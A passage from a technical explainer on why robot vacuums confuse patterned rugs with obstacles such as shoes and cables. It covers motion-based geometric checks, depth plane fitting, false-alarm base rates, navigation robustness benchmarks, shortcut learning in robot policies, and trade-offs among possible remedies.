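All three can go wrong in a home. Wheel sensors measure how far the wheels turn, so they overstate the robot's movement when the wheels slip. Suppose the sensors report 20 cm but the robot has advanced only 18 cm. A printed mark then moves to 61.0 pixels instead of the predicted 62.5, and the rug seems to lie 1.1 cm below the floor. A 5 mm cable moves to 61.7 pixels, so the robot would also place it below the floor and might drive over it.

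Xue and colleagues found that errors of this size did little harm. When they added random errors of 5 to 10% to the robot's measured distance and rotation errors of up to 0.9 degrees, the share of obstacles the system detected fell only from 77.5% to 76.6%. However, the system could also fall back on appearance, and the test averaged over many types of obstacle, so it doesn't show what happens with thin cables alone.

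On a patterned rug, a robot could estimate its motion from the pattern instead of relying on its wheels. The medallions and borders provide many points to track, and the software could find the motion that best explains most of them, then pick out anything that moves differently. This approach fails on shiny floors because they reflect the room, but a matt rug doesn't. The pattern that confuses a recogniser could therefore make the geometric check more accurate, provided the software doesn't mix up the pattern's repeated parts.

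Uneven floors cause larger errors than slipping wheels. If a robot's front and back wheels are 20 cm apart and the front ones rise 5 mm onto the edge of a rug, the camera tilts up by about 1.4 degrees. This moves the whole image down by more than 12 pixels, as far as the top of the 4 cm object moved in the earlier example. A flat rug could look like a row of obstacles just as the robot drives onto it. A motion sensor that measures tilt would let the software correct ΔR, but wheel sensors alone can't detect the tilt.

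Motion blur mainly causes missed obstacles. When Xue and colleagues blurred their test images with filters 11, 15 and 19 pixels wide, the share of obstacles detected fell from 77.5% to 68.8%, 64.0% and 57.3%, while false alarms stayed between 1.85 and 1.97 per frame. Xue and colleagues attribute the drop to 68.8% to obstacles narrower than the blur. A cable is likely to be that narrow.

The check also assumes that everything except the robot stands still. If a shadow slides 1 cm towards the robot while the robot advances 20 cm, the shadow appears 63.3 pixels below the horizon, the same place as the cable. An early camera-guided cart took ten to fifteen minutes to cover each metre, according to Moravec (1980), and the movement of shadows in that time was one reason it performed worse outdoors.

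### Moving before knowing

A robot can't use the check on its first view of a rug. Xue and colleagues required at least 20 cm of travel between the two images, because accuracy dropped significantly with less. Accuracy also dropped when the robot travelled more than a metre, since the view had changed too much.

Rotating the camera without moving it doesn't help the robot tell raised points from the floor. ΔC is then zero, and the formula becomes H = K ΔR K⁻¹, which no longer contains the floor's direction or the camera's height. Points at every height therefore move as the formula predicts. A robot vacuum's camera usually sits near its front edge, though, so it swings through a small arc as the robot turns, which gives the robot a little information.

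A robot that has stopped in front of a pattern it mistook for a shoe could check by reversing, since the geometry works in both directions. This might be reasonable for a shoe-sized object in the middle of a rug. A suspected drop is harder to check, because driving forward could send the robot down a staircase before it has confirmed that one is there.

Computing time adds to the delay. The researchers' program took 9.8 seconds per image on a desktop computer, and in that time a robot moving at 20 cm per second would travel almost 2 m. The motion measurements took 1.2 seconds of this, and finding edges and candidate boxes took 6.2. The researchers expected a better-optimised program to run in real time but didn't demonstrate one.

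### Fitting a plane to measured depths

A robot with a depth camera can separate patterns from objects without moving. It can measure the distance of many points at once, find the flat surface that most of them lie on, and treat anything well above that surface as an obstacle. A common method, RANSAC, picks three points at random, calculates the plane through them, and counts how many other points lie close to it. After many tries, it keeps the plane with the most points. Objects on the floor have little effect on the result, because planes through them usually contain fewer points than the floor.

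Yan, Schreiberhuber and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Perception of Static and Dynamic Objects with an Autonomous Floor Scrubber*, used plane fitting on a cleaning robot for supermarkets, warehouses and airports. Real floors aren't quite flat and the sensor's measurements are slightly distorted, so they let the fitted surface curve slightly instead of using a perfect plane. They also made the minimum height for an obstacle depend on distance, because depth measurements are less precise further away. The robot detected most objects taller than 2 cm within 1.3 m.

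Printed patterns don't affect this method as long as the depth measurements are right, but on shiny floors those measurements may be wrong. When Xue and colleagues tested two depth cameras on such floors, a Kinect's depth data had large gaps where the floor should have been, and a RealSense stereo camera returned completely wrong distances. A lidar worked at every angle on the same kind of floor, but the researchers considered a three-dimensional lidar too expensive for their purpose.

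The cleaning robot also looked for dirt, by searching the image for anything that didn't fit the floor's usual pattern. It sometimes mistook highlights and shadows for dirt. Yan and colleagues removed most of these errors by combining several views of each spot, because highlights and many shadows move while dirt stays in place. The robot would still mistake a single medallion in the middle of a plain rug for dirt, because the medallion stays in place too.

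Neither geometric method reliably detects a 5 mm cable from a safe distance, and better measurements would solve only part of the problem. A thick rug may stand 1 cm above the floorboards, so any height limit low enough to keep the robot off the cable would also keep it off the rug. To cross the rug and avoid the cable, the robot still depends on its recogniser to tell them apart.

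## What recognition errors do to a robot moving through a home

When a robot vacuum mistakes a rug medallion for a shoe, the error can change its route. Many robots plan routes with an occupancy grid, a map that divides the floor into small squares and marks each one as free or blocked. The software marks the squares under the detected object as blocked, then widens the blocked area so that the planner, the program that chooses the route, keeps the robot's whole body clear of it. The planner receives only this map, so it treats the medallion as it would a real shoe.

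The effect of the error depends largely on where the medallion is. Suppose the robot is 34 cm wide and the false obstacle is 15 cm wide. In the middle of a large room, the robot drives around it and leaves a patch of rug uncleaned. But if the obstacle is in the middle of an 80 cm doorway, it leaves only 32.5 cm on each side, so the robot can't get through to clean the room beyond. A ring of false obstacles can make the robot stop or circle, as the dark lines on a rug did to Krotov's Roomba.

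A falsely detected shoe could block a robot's route. Errors not caused by floor patterns have had similar effects. *Using Lidar Intensity for Robot Navigation* (2023) reports that robots that treat tall grass or beaded curtains as solid can freeze, or move back and forth without reaching their goal. In a simulation in *Sensor-based, time-critical mobility of autonomous robots in cluttered spaces* (2018), a robot made a wide turn, and false readings from its ultrasonic sensors blocked half of the passage to its target.

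Failing to detect an object causes different problems. An undetected cable can wind around the brush and stop the robot. If the robot drives over pet waste, it can spread the waste across every floor it cleans afterwards. The damage also depends on the robot's design. Yan and colleagues expected a rotating brush at the front of a floor scrubber to push most tiny objects away, but a rubber lip could catch them and interfere with cleaning.

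A designer can compare the two errors by giving each a cost. If p is the probability that a reported object is real, F the cost of avoiding a false obstacle, and M the cost of hitting a real one, avoiding the object is cheaper on average when

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose cleaning a missed patch of rug by hand takes one minute and cleaning up smeared pet waste takes an hour. The robot should then avoid anything with more than a 1.6% chance of being pet waste. For a possible cable in a doorway, untangling the brush might take 10 minutes, and vacuuming the room beyond by hand might take 20. The robot should then turn back only if the chance of a real cable is above 67%. Its confidence threshold therefore needs to vary with the object and the place.

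### Why most reports can be false

Suppose the robot divides a home's floor into 10,000 patches, and 20 of them contain a hazard. Its recogniser detects 95% of the hazards and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless patches. It therefore reports 19 of the 20 hazards and about 100 of the 9,980 harmless patches. It classifies 99% of the patches correctly, but only 16% of the hazards it reports are real.

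Better detection hardly changes this, because finding the last hazard would add only one true report. Halving the false-alarm rate would remove about 50 false reports and raise the share of true ones to 28%. True and false reports would be equally common only if the false-alarm rate fell to about 0.19%.

The false reports outnumber the true ones because hazards are rare. If 2,000 of the patches contained hazards, the same recogniser would make 1,900 true reports and 80 false ones, so 96% of its reports would be true. A manufacturer that tests on pictures with a hazard in every fifth patch could therefore greatly overestimate how reliable the recogniser will be in a home.

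An average false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between floors. Suppose 500 of the patches belong to a patterned rug, and these account for 75 of the 100 false alarms. The rate is then 15% on the rug and about 0.3% elsewhere. An owner with bare floorboards might never notice a problem, even though the same robot is nearly useless in a room with a patterned rug.

### Looking again at the same rug

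One remedy is to require several reports before the robot reacts. If errors were independent from one look to the next, requiring three reports in a row would reduce the false-alarm rate from 1% to one in a million. The detection rate would fall from 95% to 86%, so the robot would find about 17 of the 20 hazards instead of 19.

But the errors aren't independent, because the robot is looking at the same rug with the same recogniser. A medallion on the rug changes little from one frame to the next, so the recogniser usually finds the same features and gives it the same label. Suppose 80 of the 100 false alarms come from patterns that cause an error on every look, and 20 come from temporary causes such as camera noise. Requiring three reports removes nearly all of the 20 but none of the 80. The robot misses two more hazards and still drives around most of the harmless patterns it mistook for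 hazards.

Another look helps more if it provides different evidence. The robot could move closer, approach from another side, or travel far enough to check whether the pattern shifts in the camera image as a flat floor would. Cleaning the room again the next day adds very little.

*COMPRA* (2021) describes a flying robot for underground search and rescue. The robot combined several observations to make up for occasional missed detections. Its most frequent false alarms came from a wall with graffiti similar in shape and colour to the objects it was looking for, and it rejected these by checking the size of each detected object. In a home, the same check could reject a 60 cm rug medallion that the recogniser had labelled "shoe", but not a 28 cm one.

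### What manufacturers and tests report

Manufacturers such as iRobot and Ecovacs describe the limits of their recognisers partly by listing the objects their robots should recognise. A buyer can infer from such a list that a robot may run over anything not on it, but not how often the robot misses a listed object or avoids a bare rug. Warnings about dark carpets concern cliff sensors, not recognisers.

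An independent tester such as RTINGS could check a manufacturer's list of objects by putting them on a floor and counting how many the robot hits, which would measure missed detections. A robot that swerved at every dark shape would score very well if the test counted only collisions, so the tester would also have to measure false alarms by running the robot over bare patterned rugs and recording every place it avoided.

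Nobody seems to have published a test that changes only the floor pattern under a home robot. The closest is probably *RoboAug* (2026), which tested a robot arm on one task with 170 background patterns that were absent from its training, grouped as regular geometric patterns, structured designs and scattered patterns. The experiment changed only the background, but it measured how well the arm did its task, not how often it detected an object that wasn't there.

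To test how floor patterns affect a robot vacuum, a tester could print several patterns and a plain grey on sheets of the same material, so that thickness, pile and friction stayed constant. The robot would follow the same route over each sheet, first with nothing on it and then with cables and shoes in fixed positions. Comparing the patterned sheets with the grey one would show how each pattern affected false alarms and misses.

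### Navigation with damaged images

Researchers have more often tested what happens when a robot's camera image is damaged. In *ROBUSTNAV*, Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) tested simulated robots in 15 apartments not used in their training. In one task, the robot had to reach given coordinates, with a sensor that measured its position and direction. In the other, it had to find a named object, such as a television, without that sensor. Some robots had only a camera, and others also had a depth sensor.

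The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. "Spatter" simulates dirt or water droplets on the lens. All three kinds of damage were at their most severe level and affected only the camera, not the depth sensor.

| Camera image | Reach coordinates, camera only | Reach coordinates, with depth | Find object, camera only | Find object, with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.8% | 98.5% | 31.1% | 35.6% |
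| Low light | 94.4% | 99.5% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Speckle noise | 67.4% | 98.7% | 9.0% | 18.6% |
| Spatter | 33.6% | 98.9% | 6.8% | 21.1% |

When the robots had depth data, they reached the target coordinates almost every time because they could find free space without relying on the camera. Depth data helped less with finding an object, which also requires recognising it. A robot vacuum has to find free space and recognise objects, so a depth sensor could help it cross a rug but wouldn't necessarily help it distinguish a cable from another thin line.

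The types of image damage that most affected classification differed from those that most affected navigation. Speckle noise reduced a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet to 7.8%, compared with 19.7% for spatter, but the camera-only robots reached the coordinates twice as often with speckle noise as with spatter. A recogniser's score on single pictures therefore doesn't reliably predict how a robot that uses it will move.

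*NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, March 2026) tested seven newer systems, including some built on vision-language models. It damaged the camera image in eight ways, including blur, lens flare and a dark spot in the middle. Unlike the 2021 study, it also damaged the depth measurements in four ways, including random noise and the missing readings that reflective or transparent surfaces can cause.

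The researchers measured how much of its performance each system retained:

retention = average of (success with damage / success without damage)

A system that normally succeeds in 50% of attempts and averages 40% with damaged images has a retention of 0.8. Retention measures only the share of its normal performance that a system keeps, so a system that rarely succeeds can still have high retention.

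When their images were damaged, two camera-only systems, NaVid and Uni-NaVid, kept 62% and 64% of their normal success rates on one of the test collections. VLFM, which combines a depth-based map with a vision-language model, kept 94%. But random noise in the depth measurements cut VLFM's success rate from 50% to zero, while WMNav, which also uses depth, fell only from 55% to 49%. The benefit of a second sensor therefore depends on how the robot handles that sensor's errors.

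Jiang and colleagues tried several remedies on ETPNav, which plans its route mainly from depth. When they trained it on damaged images and depth measurements, with the same kind of damage throughout each journey, its retention was 0.92 for camera damage and 0.72 for depth damage. Retention was slightly lower, at 0.89 and 0.67, when the damage changed from frame to frame. They also tried distillation, in which a network already trained on damaged inputs guides the training of another. The second network's retention was 0.93 for camera damage and 0.85 for depth damage.

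The researchers also tried adapters, small sets of new weights added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. Adapters raised retention for depth damage from 0.62 to 0.89, but retention for camera damage was only 0.33. The researchers attribute the low camera result to an incompatibility with the image network. A remedy for one sensor can therefore leave the robot unreliable when another fails.

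In a small laboratory test on a real robot, the navigation model Uni-NaVid failed to reach its goal in noisy low light and when some camera frames went black. Another model, ETPNav, reached the goal in 50 steps in low light and 52 with black frames, compared with 25 under normal conditions. Training ETPNav on damaged images reduced these counts to 42 and 46.

None of these experiments changed the floor. Spatter and noise remove information from a picture, while a patterned rug produces a clear but misleading one. The results are therefore good evidence that depth measurements can compensate for a bad camera image, but only indirect evidence that they would stop a robot from avoiding a medallion.

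### Robots that follow the background

A clear but misleading picture can also change what a robot does without making it detect an object that isn't there. Many recent robot arms use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A network that turns observations into movements is called a policy, and it can learn shortcut features just as a classifier can.

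Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trained the π0 policy on two sets of demonstrations with a real robot arm. Each set had its own camera position and its own instruction. When they combined the camera position from one set with the instruction from the other, the policy often did the task that had gone with that camera position in training. It succeeded in only 20% of these mixed tests.

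Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised success to 75% and eliminated the shortcut behaviour. Adding computer-generated views from the other camera position, without new demonstrations, raised success to 55%. The policy needed examples in which the camera position no longer indicated the task.

The researchers explain the problem with a formula that also applies to pictures of floors. Suppose a manufacturer collects two equally large batches of pictures, with no floors or objects in common, and within each batch every object is equally likely to appear on every floor. The strength of the link between floor and object, from 0 to 1, is then

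link = 4 / (D + 4)

D is the variety of floors plus the variety of objects within each batch, added across both batches and measured in bits. A single floor or object counts as 0 bits, and four equally common ones count as 2. If one batch shows only a shoe on oak boards and the other only a cable on a patterned carpet, D is 0 and the link is 1, so knowing the floor is enough to know the object. With four floors and four objects in each batch, D is 8 and the link falls to 0.33. If both batches have the same floors and objects in the same proportions, the link disappears.

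More varied training data can make a robot perform worse if each variation appears with only one task or object. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions in a simulation from two to ten but gave each task its own position, another policy's success on unfamiliar combinations of task and position fell to zero. A manufacturer that photographs ten new rugs, each with a different object on it, could similarly teach a recogniser to identify the object by the rug.

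The background can be as strong a shortcut as the camera position. In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (October 2026), Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues trained a real robot to move a purple cup to the left or a green cup to the right. A blue towel lay in the background of every purple-cup demonstration. The researchers then mixed the combinations and told the robot where to put the cup. One policy followed the cup and towel instead of the instruction in every trial. When the cup's colour was the only cue in training, the same policy followed the colour instead of the instruction in 17.5% of trials.

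Another policy trained on the same demonstrations followed the cup and towel in 27.5% of trials, so the network's design and earlier training matter as well as the pictures.

Gerigk and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the image features. During training, the image part of the policy learns to make this classifier fail. This keeps changing the features that reveal the task, so the instruction becomes a more reliable sign of the task than the image features. In the towel experiment, this raised success on mixed combinations from 0% to 100% for one policy and from 47.5% to 92.5% for the other.

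The method worked less well in a simulation with different camera positions. A policy called π0.5 still used the shortcut about 90% of the time in one of three training runs, and its average success on familiar combinations fell from 66% to 45%. The method also needs a label for each task, and the researchers tested it only on pairs of tasks. Nobody seems to have tried a version for floors, which would aim to stop the floor pattern from predicting whether an obstacle is present.

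### Camera position and texture

If a policy hasn't learned to rely on the background as a shortcut, changing the background usually does much less harm than moving the camera. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten policies on simulated robot arms, changing one aspect of the scene at a time. Three papers from 2026 tested newer policies on the same benchmark. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* tested w²VLA, *RoboSeed* tested ABot-M0, and *ΔWAM* tested the policy of the same name. The table gives the policies' success rates.

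| Policy | New background texture | New camera position |
|---|---|---|
| Average of Fei's ten policies | 68% | 28% |
| w²VLA | 87.5% | 9.8% |
| ABot-M0 | 94.1% | 65.7% |
| ΔWAM | 94.1% | 60.9% |

The ten policies in Fei's study averaged 91% in unchanged scenes. A new camera position lowered every policy's score more than a new texture did, but two policies also did very badly with new textures. OpenVLA fell from 76.5% to 25.3%, and WorldVLA from 79.1% to 14.5%.

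*RoboSeed* warns that the changes differ in difficulty, so the scores don't prove that camera position matters more. The tests may move the camera a long way but change the textures only slightly. Comparisons of shape and texture in image classifiers have the same problem. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also describes policies as more sensitive to viewpoint than to background texture, but this is a summary of earlier benchmarks, and the paper's own 2,331 trials didn't vary texture.

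Policies can also depend on where objects are. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) trained a policy to pick up the named object from a table in a simulation. It succeeded in 90% of attempts when each object stayed near its usual place, and in 2% when training and testing used fully random positions. Training on 100,000 demonstrations didn't solve the problem.

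*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) includes the experiment most relevant to floors, because it changed the pattern under the objects. A real robot picked up objects from a cabinet top while the same patterned paper covered either the wall behind the cabinet or the cabinet top. The robot's success rate was 91.7% normally, 88.9% with the wall covered, 52.8% with the top covered, and 45.8% with a new camera angle.

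The same patterned paper hurt the robot's performance far more under the objects than behind them, almost as much as moving the camera did. One reason may be that the training data contained only three tables but many different backgrounds. The result comes from one policy, with 12 trials for each new pattern or camera angle. It doesn't show whether the robot mistook the pattern for an object, had trouble finding the real object, or failed for another reason.

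These results suggest that, for robots in general, dependence on a familiar camera position is often a bigger problem than texture. But a robot vacuum's camera stays at nearly the same height and angle, while its floors change from home to home. If the manufacturer trains the recogniser on pictures from that camera, the viewpoint problem should mostly disappear, and the floor pattern may become the larger difficulty. If the manufacturer instead uses photographs taken by people standing up, both problems remain.

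### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy covers every error, partly because a shoe, a cable and pet waste call for different checks.

| Remedy | Errors it can reduce | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Varied or synthetic floors in training | False alarms on new patterns | Needs each floor with and without objects |
| Pictures of false alarms from homes | False alarms on patterns that owners have | Privacy and checking the labels |
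| A depth or height sensor | Flat patterns mistaken for tall objects | Hardware, and the sensor's own errors |
| Slow approach and touch | Phantom solid objects | Time, and contact with real objects |
| Asking the owner | False alarms visible in a photograph | The owner's time |
| Remembering the answer | Repeated false alarms in one place | Missing an object that arrives later |

Training on more varied surfaces has the most direct support. In simulations of robot arms by Xie and colleagues, increasing the number of training environments from 5 to 100 reduced the largest drop in success rate from about 40 percentage points to less than 10. The researchers varied other things besides surfaces, but the principle should apply to floors. More varied training would cost the owner nothing and wouldn't slow the robot down.

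The manufacturer would have to photograph each rug with and without objects, so that the vision system doesn't learn new shortcuts. Computer-generated pictures make this cheaper. When Xing and colleagues digitally swapped objects between scenes in the training pictures, their measure of shortcut behaviour on a real robot fell from 0.8 to 0.25. But unrealistic pictures may not help, as Antonazzi and colleagues found with their less realistic views of doors.

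Pictures of false alarms from customers' homes would show which patterns cause errors in practice. Wu and colleagues greatly reduced false alarms in their detectors with only about 2,000 pictures of lookalikes, so a useful collection might not need to be huge. But customers' pictures reveal the inside of their homes, and owners sometimes label them wrongly.

A second sensor reduces either false alarms or misses, depending on how the designer combines the two outputs. Suppose the camera system detects 95% of hazards with a 1% false-alarm rate, a height sensor detects 60% with a 0.5% rate, and their errors are independent. In the example with 10,000 patches, a robot that avoids every patch flagged by either sensor would find nearly all 20 hazards but raise about 150 false alarms. If it avoided only patches flagged by both, it would raise less than one false alarm on average but find only about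 11 hazards.

The designer could require both sensors to agree for shoes, which are tall enough to measure, but not for pet waste or cables. Some sensors can miss parts of tall objects too. *Omobot* (2024), which describes a robot that looks for people who have fallen, explains that a flat lidar scan may detect the stem of an office chair but not its wider feet, so the robot can hit them. Dark rugs and shiny floors can also produce false readings, so the two sensors' errors may not be independent.

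A slow approach gives the camera a closer view and makes the check of the robot's motion more accurate. If the robot still can't decide, it can gently touch the supposed shoe with its bumper. This would quickly reveal whether the shoe is only a medallion on the floor, but it's unsuitable for pet waste, and a bumper may pass over a cable. Spending 10 seconds on each of 100 phantom obstacles would also add almost 17 minutes to every cleaning run.

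The robot can instead send the owner a photograph to check, as iRobot's app does. A person can usually tell a medallion from a shoe immediately. But when only 16% of the reports are true, an owner who receives a hundred of them may start pressing "Not an obstacle" without looking. A flag for unfamiliar inputs would add more questions about harmless rugs.

If the robot remembered the answers, it would ask fewer questions, because most false alarms come from the same patterns every time. Suppose it remembers that 80 places on the map are harmless and ignores any later report from them. If hazards appear there as often as elsewhere, on 20 patches in every 10,000, those 80 places will contain an average of 0.16 hazards per run. The robot would drive into a real object about once every six runs.

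It would be safer to store a picture of the empty rug along with its location, and ignore a report only if the rug still looks the same. The robot would then check again if someone dropped a sock on the medallion. Changes in lighting would cause some unnecessary checks, and the robot could still miss a thin dark cable lying along a dark border.
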